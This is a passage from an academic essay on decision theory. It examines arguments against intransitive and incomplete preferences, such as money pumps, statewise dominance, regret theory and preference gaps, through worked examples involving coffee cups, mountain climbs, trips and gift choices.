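Mongin thinks a more serious problem is that the tickets work only if the drinker ranks the cups the same way in every state, and people's preferences can change with the state. Decision theorists call such preferences state-dependent, and Mongin calls them event-dependent (an event is a set of states).

In Mongin's main example, a rock climber is choosing among three climbs for next year:

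- A is Mont Blanc, at 4,810 metres.
- B is Gran Paradiso, at 4,061 metres.
- C is Monte Rosa, at 4,633 metres.

The climber doesn't know what condition they will be in by then. They will find all three climbs equally dull if their condition is excellent and equally horrendous if it is mediocre. They will care which mountain they climb only if their condition is fair, and even then they can tell two climbs apart only if the heights differ enough. In fair condition, they prefer Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso and are indifferent between Monte Rosa and either of the others.

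Suppose the exploiter uses the climber's condition instead of the die. State 1 is excellent condition, state 2 is mediocre and state 3 is fair. The tickets tie in the first two states whatever they offer. In state 3, L₁ gives Monte Rosa, L₂ gives Mont Blanc and L₃ gives Gran Paradiso. The climber therefore prefers L₂ to L₃ and is indifferent in the other two comparisons, which is the same PII pattern as before.

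Rearranging the prizes cannot produce a cycle, because the climber has only one strict preference between prizes. A cycle of three tickets needs three strict preferences, and each has to come from some state in which one prize is better than another. Mongin shows that a suitable set of tickets exists exactly when the agent has at least three strict preferences between prizes, counted across all the states.

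State-dependence does not always block the argument. Mongin also describes someone who is superstitious about colours and bets on a roulette wheel with red, blue and green areas. Suppose this person has the usual PII preferences on red and green, but on blue they prefer B to A instead of A to B. The original tickets no longer form a cycle, because L₃ is now worse than L₁ on blue. But the person still has one strict preference on each colour, and the exploiter can restore the cycle by swapping A and B in the column for blue.

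State-dependence also makes it harder to know what the agent believes. Someone who doesn't care which prize they get on red will bet the same way as someone who is certain that red can't come up. Mongin notes that when preferences depend on events, we cannot infer unique subjective probabilities from a person's bets alone. An exploiter who watched the climber choose tickets might not be able to tell whether the climber was indifferent between the prizes in excellent condition or was certain of not reaching that condition.

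### Can a die solve the climber's problem?

The obvious reply is to use a die roll instead of the climber's condition. The climber doesn't care about the numbers on a die, so their preferences should be the same whichever number comes up.

Mongin rejects this reply. In a theory of rational preference, a state of the world has to settle everything the agent is uncertain about. Rolling a die leaves the climber uncertain about their condition and adds a second uncertainty, so there are now nine states, one for each combination of condition and die result. If we group these states only by die result, each group contains states in which the climber has different preferences. Mongin concludes that the climber has no definite preferences within a group, so the difficulty remains.

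But the exploiter can apply statewise dominance to all nine states without grouping them. In the six states where the climber is in excellent or mediocre condition, all the prizes tie. The other three states are as follows:

| State | L₁ | L₂ | L₃ | Strict preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair condition, die shows 1 or 2 | A | B | C | L₁ over L₂ |
| Fair condition, die shows 3 or 4 | B | C | A | L₃ over L₁ |
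| Fair condition, die shows 5 or 6 | C | A | B | L₂ over L₃ |

L₁ is better than L₂ in one of the nine states and no worse in the other eight. The same is true of L₂ compared with L₃, and of L₃ compared with L₁. If the climber assigns some probability to each of these three states, statewise dominance produces the full cycle. Using the die turns one strict preference into three, the number Mongin's condition requires.

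The cycle is harder to construct when the climber's preferences in one condition conflict with those in another. Suppose they would prefer Gran Paradiso to Mont Blanc in excellent condition, because it is quieter. When the die shows 1 or 2, L₁ is then better than L₂ if they are in fair condition but worse if they are in excellent condition, so neither ticket dominates. The exploiter can avoid this problem by writing tickets that all give Mont Blanc unless the climber is in fair condition. The tickets then differ only where the climber has the PII preferences, and the cycle returns.

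### Preferences that hold only on average

The climber originally stated their preferences without mentioning their condition. Mongin offers two ways to understand this. The climber may have assumed fair condition, in which case tickets that depend on fair condition are enough. Or the stated preferences may be a kind of average that already accounts for uncertainty about their condition.

On the second interpretation, the climber's preferences could be transitive in each condition and still form a PII pattern when the climber considers all three together. Tickets that depend on one condition would then be useless, because the pattern doesn't exist in any single condition.

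The exploiter would have to offer each climb before the climber's condition is known, and use the die to choose which climb to offer. A roll of 2 gives the climber no information about their future health, so if they prefer Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso overall, they should still prefer it after learning the result. Mongin's claim that the climber has no definite preferences within a group is hard to reconcile with this interpretation, since the stated preferences were themselves averages over different conditions.

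This version needs a broader rule than statewise dominance. In his 2022 book, Gustafsson uses one that compares gambles event by event and allows the prize in each event to be uncertain. A climber who accepts dominance only between fully specified outcomes can reject the broader rule. Mongin's objection therefore has some force against the narrower form of the argument, though it affects fewer people than the original example suggests.

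### Putting the condition into the prize

We could also try to remove state-dependence by describing the prizes in more detail. Gustafsson defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. On this definition, climbing Mont Blanc in fair condition and climbing it in excellent condition are different outcomes. The climber's preferences between outcomes are then the same in every state, because their condition is part of each outcome.

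This makes the preferences easier to describe, but tickets that depend only on the climber's condition still don't work. L₁ would have to give the climber Mont Blanc in fair condition in a state where their condition is excellent, which is impossible. The exploiter still needs the die. If the tickets apply only when the climber is in fair condition, the exploiter can assign any of the three climbs to any number on the die without creating an impossible outcome.

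Redescription also has a poor reputation. Mongin says that Leonard Savage claimed to overcome state-dependence by remodelling the situation, and that many people now reject this as ad hoc. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović examines attempts to protect transitivity and other requirements from counterexamples by describing outcomes more finely, and cites John Broome's warning that this can make the requirements vacuous. If any difference can make two outcomes distinct, we can describe every apparent violation of transitivity as a preference among more than three things.

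Gustafsson's rule that outcomes are the same when rationality requires indifference between them limits this somewhat. The climber can reasonably care about being fit on a mountain, but it is less clear that someone can reasonably care whether their coffee arrived after a red or a blue result. If not, the superstitious gambler's preferences are already irrational for another reason. Otherwise, the exploiter needs a device whose results this gambler doesn't care about, such as a die instead of coloured areas.

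Mongin is correct that the argument cannot cover every conceivable agent. It fails only for people whose tastes change with the result of every possible chance device, because no set of states provides the three strict preferences. The coffee drinker and the traveller don't have such tastes, and if they accept statewise dominance, a die is enough to turn their indifference into a cycle.

The die doesn't have to be fair, since the argument needs only positive probabilities. If it is fair, the cycle looks rather strange, because the drinker strictly prefers some tickets to others even though every ticket gives a one-in-three chance of each cup.

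## Must someone with intransitive preferences give up statewise dominance?

It seems natural for the drinker to be indifferent among tickets that offer the same chances of the same cups, yet statewise dominance requires strict preferences among them. This conflict arises before anyone offers a trade, so the drinker can't avoid it by refusing to trade.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

Under the relabelling principle, an agent should be indifferent between two lotteries that give the same chances of the same outcomes. If every number on the die is equally likely, it shouldn't matter which numbers win which cup.

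The following claims are inconsistent:

- It can be rational to have PII preferences (A ≻ B, B ~ C, A ~ C).
- Rationality requires statewise dominance.
- Rationality requires the relabelling principle.

The proof needs only two of the tickets. Across the three states, L₁ gives A, B and C, while L₂ gives B, C and A.

1. Each ticket gives a one-in-three chance of each cup, so by relabelling L₁ ~ L₂.
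2. L₁ gives a better cup in state 1 and an equally good one in states 2 and 3, so by statewise dominance L₁ ≻ L₂.
3. Nobody can be indifferent between two tickets and also strictly prefer one of them.

The same tickets cause trouble for the other two intransitive patterns. With a strict cycle, L₁ is better in all three states, so the agent must prefer it even under the weaker dominance rule, which applies only when one lottery is better in every state. Someone with a strict cycle who wants to keep relabelling must therefore reject this weaker rule, which Pruss, in *Strict Dominance and Symmetry*, counts among the least controversial in decision theory. Someone with either of the remaining patterns needs to reject only the stronger rule.

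### When does relabelling apply?

Relabelling is much less convincing when the agent doesn't know the odds. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, reanalysed an experiment in which 154 people divided money among three possible states. Subjects knew that one state had a probability of one third, but not how the remaining two thirds was divided between the other two. The researchers scored how well each person's choices fitted various kinds of preferences. A score of 0.9 means that inconsistent choices wasted about a tenth of the person's budget.

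When the researchers required subjects to treat only the two states with unknown probabilities alike, 68.2 percent scored above 0.9, but the figure fell to 44.8 percent when subjects had to treat all three states alike. Some people apparently care whether they know a probability, which is a reason to use a fair die to state the conflict.

Infinitely many states cause a different problem. Pruss shows that one wager on a spinner can always pay more than another even though the two differ only in where the zero mark is. (The proof uses the axiom of choice, a standard assumption in set theory.) This can't happen with a die and sums of money, because rearranging a finite list of sums can't put a larger sum in every position. The conflict over the coffee tickets comes from the drinker's preferences, not from the die.

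### Keeping transitivity

One way out is to conclude that PII preferences are irrational. *Sources of transitivity* (2022) reports that almost every philosopher who discusses the transitivity of "better than" endorses it. But that principle covers only strict comparisons. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. The coffee drinker doesn't violate it, because PII contains only one strict preference. The consensus therefore gives little direct support to the rules about ties.

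*Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness* suggests a way of deciding what to give up. It discusses a puzzle from the philosopher Larry Temkin, using a list of twelve unpleasant experiences that runs from a month of excruciating torture to many years with a mosquito bite. Each is slightly milder than the one before but lasts much longer, so it seems worse. Yet the mosquito bite seems better than the torture, which completes a cycle.

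The paper recommends giving up whichever belief is least credible. The belief that the bite is better than the torture is a single judgement about a stark contrast, whereas the belief that every experience is better than the next combines eleven judgements, each about a difficult trade-off. The paper therefore argues for doubting the second belief before doubting transitivity.

The same method counts against the coffee drinker's ties. The drinker can use cup B to work out that A is sweeter than C, so a drinker who wants sweetness has a reason to give up the tie between A and C. The traveller, who is indifferent between Florida and California and remains so when a dollar is added to California, has no such reason. For the traveller, the ties may be at least as credible as the two principles about lotteries.

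### Caring about what the other ticket would have paid

Regret theory gives up relabelling. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, and independently David Bell, proposed it in 1982. On this theory, people compare what they get with what they would have got from the other option in the same state.

In a general form, an agent prefers lottery x to lottery y when

p₁ψ(x₁, y₁) + p₂ψ(x₂, y₂) + … + pₙψ(xₙ, yₙ) > 0.

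Here p₁ is the probability of state 1, and x₁ and y₁ are the two lotteries' prizes in that state. The function ψ measures the advantage of getting one prize when the other was the alternative. Swapping the prizes reverses its sign, so ψ(x, y) = −ψ(y, x).

For the coffee drinker, ψ(A, B) is positive and the other two pairs of cups score zero, so L₁ beats L₂ by ⅓ψ(A, B), as statewise dominance requires. In state 1, a drinker with L₁ can be glad to have avoided cup B. In the other states, their cup tastes the same as the one they missed, so they have nothing to regret. Both tickets give the same chances of each cup, but only L₂ carries a chance of regret.

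This drinker can still accept a narrower relabelling rule, which allows us to exchange the prizes of two equally likely states. Exchanging the first two prizes of L₁ gives a ticket with B, A and C, and exchanging the last two prizes of that ticket gives L₂. Under regret theory, the drinker is indifferent to each exchange but not between L₁ and L₂. We can derive the full rule from the narrower one only by assuming that indifference is transitive.

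In its original version, regret theory gives every sure outcome a single score, so preferences among sure things are transitive. Preferences among lotteries can still form a cycle if large regrets count disproportionately. Suppose a drinker with a perfect palate scores the cups at 1.2 for A, 0.6 for C and 0 for B, and cubes each difference in score. L₁ has one advantage of 1.2 over L₂, which counts for 1.728, and two disadvantages of 0.6, which together count for 0.432. The drinker therefore prefers L₁ to L₂, and by the same calculation L₂ to L₃ and L₃ to L₁, even though the drinker's preferences among the cups are transitive.

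In *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory* (1987), Loomes and Sugden extended regret theory to choices among more than two actions. They showed that under their version, a person whose pairwise preferences cycle doesn't trade forever and can't be "money-pumped" into bankruptcy. This answers the money pump that runs for many rounds, but doesn't by itself answer the Upfront Money Pump, in which the agent pays only once, to keep what they already have.

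In *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory*, Sugden (1993) derived a form of regret theory from axioms resembling those Leonard Savage used for expected utility, but without transitivity. To do this, Sugden had to strengthen some of the remaining axioms and redefine what it means for one event to be as probable as another.

### Turning down a better chance of the better cup

Someone who ignores relabelling may reject a lottery that is plainly better. Suppose we raise the score of every prize on L₂ by 0.1. The new lottery offers one-in-three chances of 0.1, 0.7 and 1.3, while L₁ offers the same chances of 0, 0.6 and 1.2. But the drinker who cubes differences still prefers L₁, because its single advantage of 1.1 counts for 1.331, while its two disadvantages of 0.7 together count for only 0.686.

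The improved ticket first-order stochastically dominates L₁, which means that for any score, its chance of reaching at least that score is no lower than L₁'s, and for some scores it is higher. *Stochastic Dominance in Regret Theory* (1990) shows that regret theory, in general, requires violations of the principle that a stochastically dominant option should be preferred.

The original coffee drinker faces a similar problem. Someone draws one of five numbered slips, each equally likely, and the drinker chooses between two new tickets:

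| Slip | Ticket M | Ticket N | Drinker's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | A ≻ B |
| 2 or 3 | B | C | B ~ C |
| 4 or 5 | C | A | C ~ A |

Ticket M is better on slip 1 and ties on the other four, so statewise dominance requires the drinker to prefer it. But M gives a 20 percent chance of A and a 40 percent chance of B, while N gives a 40 percent chance of A, a 20 percent chance of B, and the same chance of C as M. The drinker prefers A to B, so N looks clearly better.

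A regret theorist can reply that N's extra chance of A comes only on slips where M would have given C, which tastes the same. That could matter to someone who will look back and compare, but not to the drinker in the example, who cares only about how the coffee tastes and will taste only one cup.

The result is even harder to accept in the traveller's case. Let A be California plus $1, B be California, and C be Florida. Tickets M and N then give the same overall chances of California and Florida, but N gives a better chance of the extra dollar. Statewise dominance still requires the traveller to choose M.

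### Judging lotteries by their chances alone

In the 1980s, Peter Fishburn developed a theory that allows intransitive preferences but satisfies the relabelling principle. It applies to probability distributions, so it makes no difference which state produces which prize. The agent compares every possible prize of one lottery with every possible prize of the other, as if the lotteries were independent, and weights each comparison by the probability of that pair.

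L₁ and L₂ have nine equally likely pairs of outcomes. In one pair, L₁ gives A and L₂ gives B, and in another the reverse happens. These two cancel out and the other seven are ties, so the drinker is indifferent between L₁ and L₂. The chance that N gives A and M gives B is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, while the chance of the reverse is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The drinker therefore prefers N to M, contrary to statewise dominance.

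Timothy Luke Williamson also rejected statewise dominance in a 2021 thesis. Anyone who rejects it has to explain which cases of dominance still hold, because many are hard to give up.

Fishburn's formula needlessly violates statewise dominance for the drinker whose doctor has set a limit of one lump, and whose preferences are PPI: A ≻ B, B ≻ C, A ~ C. Suppose two tickets both give A with a probability of 90 percent, and in the remaining 10 percent of cases the first gives B and the second gives C. The first ticket is better in one state and identical in the other. But if the two strict preferences are equally strong, the formula ranks the second ticket higher, because the drinker is indifferent between its C and the first ticket's likely prize, A, but prefers the second ticket's likely A to the first ticket's B. The comparison between A and B shouldn't matter, since there is no state in which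 one ticket gives A and the other gives B.

### Is the fault in the drinker or the principle?

Another drinker who violates statewise dominance uses Luce's scores, which are 1.2 for A, 0.6 for C and 0 for B, and prefers one option to another only if it scores more than 1 point higher. If this drinker judges tickets by their average score, they are indifferent among L₁ to L₃, because each ticket averages (1.2 + 0 + 0.6) ÷ 3 = 0.6.

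By the drinker's own tastes, L₁ is better than L₂ in state 1 and no worse in the other two states. L₁'s score, however, is 1.2 higher in state 1 and 0.6 lower in each of the others. Each disadvantage is too small to taste, but together they cancel the advantage. A drinker who cares about the underlying sweetness has a good reason to be indifferent between L₁ and L₂, and statewise dominance is mistaken because it counts small differences as no difference.

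The averaging drinker still makes a mistake in other cases. For example, suppose one ticket for a coin toss gives A on heads and another gives B, while both give C on tails. Their averages are 0.9 and 0.3, which differ by less than 1, so the drinker is indifferent between them, even though the first ticket is better on heads and the same on tails. The drinker would prefer the first ticket only if the chance of heads were more than five in six.

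These cases suggest a narrower dominance rule. An agent should prefer one lottery to another if it gives either a better prize or exactly the same prize in every state, and a better prize in some state with positive probability. Indifference in the coin case violates this rule, but the rule doesn't apply to L₁ and L₂, because they give different cups in the states where the agent is indifferent between their prizes. Fishburn's formula satisfies the rule for PII preferences.

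With equally likely states, the narrower rule conflicts with relabelling only when the agent has a strict cycle. Suppose two tickets contain the same prizes in a different order, and the first gives the better prize wherever they differ. Take a state where the first gives X and the second gives Y, so that X ≻ Y. The first ticket must give Y in some other state where the second gives a different prize, Z, so Y ≻ Z. If we continue this way, a prize must eventually repeat, because there are only finitely many, and the preferences then form a strict cycle. People with PII or PPI preferences have no strict cycle, so they can accept both principles.

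The full rule is more attractive if we think of tied prizes as interchangeable. They are interchangeable when all of a person's preferences are transitive, strict ones included, because anything better than one of two tied prizes is then also better than the other. The coffee drinker's tied prizes aren't interchangeable, since A and C tie but only A is better than B. The part of statewise dominance that deals with ties is therefore least secure for the people whose preferences Gustafsson wants to criticise with it. Someone who finds the full rule obvious may still use it against PII preferences, but they can't expect a defender of those preferences to agree that tied prizes are always interchangeable.

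### Combining goods instead of states

The philosopher Michael Huemer makes a similar argument about what is better, rather than what someone prefers. *In defence of repugnance* (Huemer 2008) defends the view that for any population of happy people, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better. One can resist arguments for this view by denying that "better than" is transitive. Huemer offers his Dominance Argument in reply to people who deny transitivity.

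We can apply the argument to the twelve unpleasant experiences. Suppose one package contains the odd-numbered experiences and the other the even-numbered ones. If we compare the first experience with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, the odd-numbered experience is better in every pair, so the odd package seems better. But we can also compare the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on, ending with the twelfth and the first. The even-numbered experience is then better in every pair, including the last, where a mosquito bite replaces torture. So the even package seems better too, but two packages can't each be better than the other.

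In this version nobody rolls a die, so the agent can't avoid the conclusion by saying that it matters which prize comes up in which state. We can also extend the argument to ties. Suppose the coffee drinker gets all three cups, and we compare A with B, B with C and C with A. The first cup is better in one of these pairs and the other two pairs are ties, so the package of three cups would have to be better than itself.

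The premise that a package is better if its parts are better is also easier to doubt, because the recipient gets every part, so the parts can interact and small differences can add up, as with the boxes of ornaments. Huemer's case is stronger against Temkin's list than against the coffee drinker, because every pair in the list contains a strict difference.

Huemer (2012), in *Against Equality and Priority*, uses a dominance principle for people, which says that one possible world is better overall than another if it is better for every individual who exists in either. Huemer combines this principle with the transitivity of "better than" and a premise about total and average welfare, and concludes that equality has no value in itself. Someone who rejects transitivity can therefore reject that conclusion and keep the dominance principle.

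In *Mereological Dominance and the Logic of Better-Than*, Goodrich (2016) concludes that people who think "better than" is non-transitive have a plausible response to the Dominance Argument. One possible response is that the two ways of pairing the experiences are equally arbitrary, so neither settles which package is better. This fits Baumann's view of value as comparative. But anyone who responds this way needs another way to compare the packages, since the two pairings give opposite answers.

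## Does it matter whether the agent is indifferent or has no preference at all?

Statewise dominance applies only when one lottery's prize ranks at least as high as the other's in every state. The traveller can therefore escape the argument from the die tickets by saying that Florida and California don't tie but have a preferential gap between them, so that neither trip ranks at least as high as the other. The traveller then prefers California plus $1 to California and has a gap between Florida and each of those. These preferences violate completeness but not transitivity, which applies only to two weak preferences in a row, so a defender of expected utility theory needs a separate argument against such gaps.

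### Adding a dollar to the egg

Suppose someone can have either a Fabergé egg or their long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither to the other. As with the apple and the orange, we can test for a tie by adding a small bonus, here a dollar, to the egg. Most people who were torn between the egg and the album would still be torn, which suggests that they had a gap.

Lederman's *Of marbles and matchsticks* describes Mira, who loves marbles and matchsticks for different reasons. She cannot decide whether to trade two marbles for four matchsticks. She would rather get five matchsticks for them than four, but she is just as undecided when offered five.

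Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. Ronald de Sousa first presented it in 1974, and Ruth Chang has defended it most fully. Chang's example is a choice between careers in law and philosophy, where raising the lawyer's salary by $1,000 doesn't make law the better career. With the egg as A, the album as B and the egg plus a dollar as A+, the argument runs as follows:

1. The person prefers neither A nor B to the other.
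2. They prefer A+ to A.
3. They do not prefer A+ to B.
4. If A and B tied, they would have to prefer A+ to B.
5. So A and B do not tie, and the person has a gap between them.

The fourth step is the strict-indifferent rule, which is part of transitivity. In *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, Raleigh points out that someone who accepts completeness can use the first three steps to reject this rule. By completeness, a person who prefers neither A nor B must be indifferent between them. Since they also prefer A+ to A but not to B, the rule is false. The first three steps are compatible with completeness or with the rule, but not with both. A third response, which Raleigh attributes to Donald Regan, is to reject those steps, because a fully rational person who felt torn would conclude only that they were unsure which option they should prefer.

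Messerli and Reuter tried to state the argument without using transitivity. They reasoned that if A and B are equally good, we can replace one with the other in any comparison, so "A+ is better than A" becomes "A+ is better than B". Raleigh replies that this treats "equally good" as if it meant "identical". Two things can be equally good without being interchangeable, and anyone who assumes they are always interchangeable is assuming transitivity again.

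### Which ties are really gaps?

De Sousa's original case has the same structure as the traveller's. A woman seems indifferent between keeping her virtue and taking $1,000, and between keeping it and taking $1,500, but she prefers $1,500 to $1,000. De Sousa noted that this violates the transitivity of indifference, and concluded that her virtue and the money are incomparable. Anyone who tests for a tie by sweetening one option will also conclude that the traveller's options are incomparable.

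The test can also reclassify the coffee drinker, who is indifferent between cups B and C. Adding two lumps of sugar to B turns it into A, which the drinker prefers to B but not to C. If every improvement must break a real tie, the drinker has a preference gap between B and C rather than indifference. But adding 10 cents to B does break the tie if the drinker cares about small amounts of money. The result depends on what we add, so we have to decide whether every improvement must break a tie or only some.

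A definition could separate indifference from a preferential gap, where the agent neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them. John Broome counts two things as equally good only if anything better or worse than one is also better or worse than the other. Gustafsson avoids a similar definition for preferences because it would make transitivity true by stipulation, when the aim is to argue for it. He stipulates only that if there is a gap between two options, there is also a gap between one of them and some slightly worse version of the other. Without some such difference, the distinction would have no practical effect. If we took someone who satisfies expected utility theory and relabelled all their indifference as gaps, they would be no easier to exploit.

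The reclassification is more convincing for the traveller than for the drinker, because the traveller is stuck in much the same way as Mira, while cups B and C taste the same to the drinker. Someone who thinks that an honest report of "these are equally good to me" is enough for indifference will reject the sweetening test and still count the drinker's ties as indifference.

Replacing indifference with a preference gap also helps only with PII. In PPI, where A ≻ B, B ≻ C and A ~ C, the agent would still strictly prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C, so transitivity would still fail.

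### Two trades for the price of a dollar

In 1997, Chang described a money pump for people with gaps. Suppose the person has the egg (A). A dealer offers to swap it for the album (B), and then to swap the album for the egg less $1 (A−). The person prefers A to A− but has a gap between the album and either of them. Their choices are therefore:

1. Keep A, or go on.
2. Take A−, or keep B.

They might trade the egg for the album, since they don't prefer the egg, and then trade the album for A−, since they don't prefer the album to that either. They would then have paid a dollar to get back the egg they started with. But the pump is non-forcing, because they could just as reasonably keep the egg at the start or stop with the album, in which case the dealer has only exchanged an album for an egg.

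Gustafsson argues that if the person accepted both trades, the first would be the mistake. The second can't be, because by then they can no longer keep the egg for free, and they don't prefer the album to A−. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the person does later, so accepting the first trade is a mistake even for someone who then keeps the album.

This gives a precaution principle. An agent should take X if refusing it leads to a choice between X− and Y, and the agent doesn't prefer Y to X−. Refusing could leave the agent with X−, a worse version of X, and the alternative is Y, which the agent doesn't prefer even to X−.

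Włodek Rabinowicz has questioned the argument's assumption that an irrational series of choices must contain an irrational choice. Suppose the person is undecided between two complete rankings, one with the album above both versions of the egg (A and A−) and one with the album below both. The first trade makes sense on one ranking and the second on the other, but neither ranking supports making both trades, because both put A above A−. Gustafsson replies that a ban on the whole series is no use to the person if it never rules out a choice at any particular moment. Rabinowicz's example also has the person either consider the trades one at a time or wrongly expect to keep the album.

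The precaution principle protects the person from Chang's pump by telling them to keep the egg. It doesn't help in a variation by Peter Hammond, in which the first choice leads either to a choice between A− and B or to a choice between B− and A. Either way, they might end up paying for something they could have had free. But they might also pay nothing, so the dealer still isn't guaranteed a profit.

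### The Precaution Money Pump

Gustafsson uses the precaution principle to build a forcing pump. The person has the egg, and accepting any offer ends the trading. We assume that the gap between the egg and the album survives a dollar or two off the egg, or a dollar off the album. The dealer announces four offers:

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg (A−), or go on.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg (A−−), or go on.
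3. Swap the egg for the album (B), or go on.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1 (B−), or keep the egg (A).

The person works backwards:

- At the fourth offer, I prefer neither B− nor A, so I might take either.
- At the third, going on could leave me with B−, which is worse than B, and I don't prefer the egg to B−. By the precaution principle, I should take the album.
- At the second, I would therefore be choosing between A−− and B. I prefer neither, so I might do either.
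- At the first, going on could leave me with A−−, which is worse than A−, and I don't prefer the album to A−−. By the precaution principle, I should pay the dollar.

They pay $1 for an egg they could have kept by refusing every offer. If their gaps are robust enough, the dealer can line up many rounds of this pump, with smaller and smaller fees, and charge them a large sum at the start to avoid all the rounds.

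The pump works only if the gap remains when a fee is attached to either option. Gustafsson defends this assumption by arguing that a gap involves some perplexity about how the options compare. If the perplexity is great enough for the gap to remain when the egg comes with a one-dollar fee, the gap should also remain when the album comes with one.

The third offer is easier to dispute. The person refuses to go on because they might later choose badly, even though they could keep the egg. If they think there is only a tiny chance that they would take B−, going on resembles a lottery that almost certainly gives them the egg. It would be strange if a tiny risk of losing a dollar settled the comparison between the egg and the album when a guaranteed difference of a dollar could not.

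If the agent were indifferent between the egg and the album, statewise dominance would explain why the tiny risk matters. The album would be as good as the egg and better than B−, so it would be better than any lottery between the egg and B−. If there is a gap instead, this explanation fails, and Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, reject the rule that would replace it. The rule requires an agent to prefer one lottery to another if they prefer its prize in some state and don't prefer the other lottery's prize in any state. Suppose the three prizes on the die tickets are the egg plus $1, the egg and the album. Each ticket then has a better prize than the next in one state, with gaps in the other two, so the rule produces a cycle of strict preferences. Francis and Gustafsson conclude that if gaps are rational, the rule is false.

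Gustafsson draws the opposite conclusion from the same kind of cycle when the person is indifferent between some of the options. He then keeps the dominance rule and rejects the preferences. That is reasonable if indifference and having no preference are plainly different attitudes. It is harder to defend when a small payment does not break the indifference, since the person then behaves the same way in either case.

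His argument for the precaution principle doesn't depend on treating one's own later choice as a lottery, so none of this refutes it. But someone who finds the principle plausible because of the lottery comparison should trust it less in cases involving gaps.

### Replacing the gaps with ties

Gustafsson says that a variation of this pump works on people whose ties survive small sourings. The traveller is such a person, so we can check it step by step. They start with the trip to Florida, and a few cents never settle the comparison with California:

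| Offer | What going on could lead to | What the traveller does |
|---|---|---|
| 4. California less 25 cents, or keep Florida | Florida, which ties | May do either |
| 3. California | Florida, which ties, or California less 25 cents, which is worse | Accepts |
| 2. Florida less 50 cents | California, which ties | May do either |
| 1. Florida less 25 cents | Florida less 50 cents, which is worse, or California, which ties | Accepts |

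Every step of the argument still holds, and the traveller pays 25 cents to keep a trip they already had. The precaution principle still applies because it requires only that the agent not prefer the alternative, which is true whether the agent is indifferent or has no preference at all. The step involving the third offer is now better supported, at least for a traveller who accepts statewise dominance.

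Someone who is sure that two options are equal isn't perplexed, so Gustafsson's reason for assuming that fees on either side leave the comparison unsettled no longer applies. The assumption needs a new defense. We can argue instead that the traveller weighs the trips so roughly that a small change to one is as hard to detect as a small change to the other. It would be odd if 25 cents off the California trip settled the comparison when 25 cents off the Florida trip did not.

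The coin-counting drinker escapes this pump because any fee ends their indifference, but the souring repair applies to them. The traveller could also escape by never taking an option they like less than one they turned down earlier. They would then keep Florida at the fourth offer.

### How much depends on completeness?

Gustafsson's arguments for the axioms of expected utility theory build on one another. The money pump for completeness doesn't use the other axioms, but the argument for transitivity assumes completeness, and the arguments for Independence and Continuity assume both. Even if people may rationally have gaps in their preferences, some of these arguments may still establish something.

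For full transitivity, that is correct. Once we allow gaps, each pair of options can stand in four relations, so three options give 64 possible patterns. Of these, 35 violate transitivity:

| Pattern | Ways to fill it in | Does Gustafsson's case against it need completeness? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict cycle | 2 | No |
| PPI | 6 | No |
| PII | 6 | No |
| Two weak preferences in a row, then a gap between the ends | 21 | Yes |

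In the last row, someone ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, but has a gap between A and C. Gustafsson rules out these patterns by ruling out all gaps. If gaps are rational, he has no separate argument against these patterns.

The other fourteen patterns are loops of weak preferences with at least one strict preference. Gustafsson gives two arguments against such loops, and each works for any number of options. One is the souring repair, which uses small fees to turn each tie in the loop into a strict preference.

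The other extends the die tickets. For a loop of n options, we write n tickets whose prizes depend on which of n possible events occurs. The first ticket gives the options in order, from A₁ to Aₙ. Each later ticket shifts the prizes by one place, so the second gives A₂ to Aₙ and then A₁. Each ticket's prize is at least as good as the next ticket's in every event and better in one, so by dominance the tickets form a strict cycle.

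Denying completeness does not answer either argument, because neither compares options between which the agent has a gap. Someone who is permitted to have gaps elsewhere could still be irrational for having PPI or PII preferences. A critic can still dispute the arguments' premises by denying that a fee breaks every tie or that dominance holds for tied prizes.

The Strict-Preference Money Pump for PPI also works without completeness if we accept the precaution principle. Gustafsson uses completeness there only to show that the drinker ranks C plus 10 cents at least as high as A, and so should take it at the third offer. He adds that the precaution principle, which doesn't depend on this ranking, requires the same choice.

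Part of Gustafsson's case for Independence also holds without completeness. Maurice Allais described people who prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. Gustafsson's money pump against them starts from those two strict preferences, so it doesn't matter whether they have gaps in their preferences between other options. But without completeness, he can't establish the stronger form of Independence that expected utility theory requires.

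### When gaps lead to intransitive preferences

People with gaps may find it hard to keep their preferences transitive once chance is involved. *Hard Choices Made Harder* describes two closed boxes, each containing one of two vacations. A coin toss decides which vacation goes in which box, and someone then adds $20 to the larger box. You are torn between the vacations, and $20 wouldn't change that. The larger box seems better, because it offers the same chances of the same vacations, plus $20. But however the coin lands, you won't prefer the larger box's contents to the smaller one's.

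Under the Never Worse Principle, you shouldn't prefer one option to another that never does worse than it. The smaller box never does worse than the larger one, so you shouldn't prefer the larger one. Doody (2019) argues in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* that any plausible decision theory for people with incomplete preferences that obeys this principle will violate transitivity of strict preference, so ties can't explain the violation.

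Three tickets and two coin tosses show how this can happen. A and B are the vacations:

| Tosses | Ticket U | Ticket V | Ticket W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | A + $20 | B + $10 | B |
| Heads, tails | B + $20 | A + $10 | A |
| Tails, heads | A + $20 | A + $10 | B |
| Tails, tails | B + $20 | B + $10 | A |

All three tickets give an even chance of each vacation. U pays $10 more than V, and they give the same vacation when the first toss is tails, but there is a gap between their prizes when it is heads. It seems right to prefer U to V and, for similar reasons, V to W. But U and W give different vacations whatever happens, so W never does worse than U, and the Never Worse Principle forbids preferring U to W.

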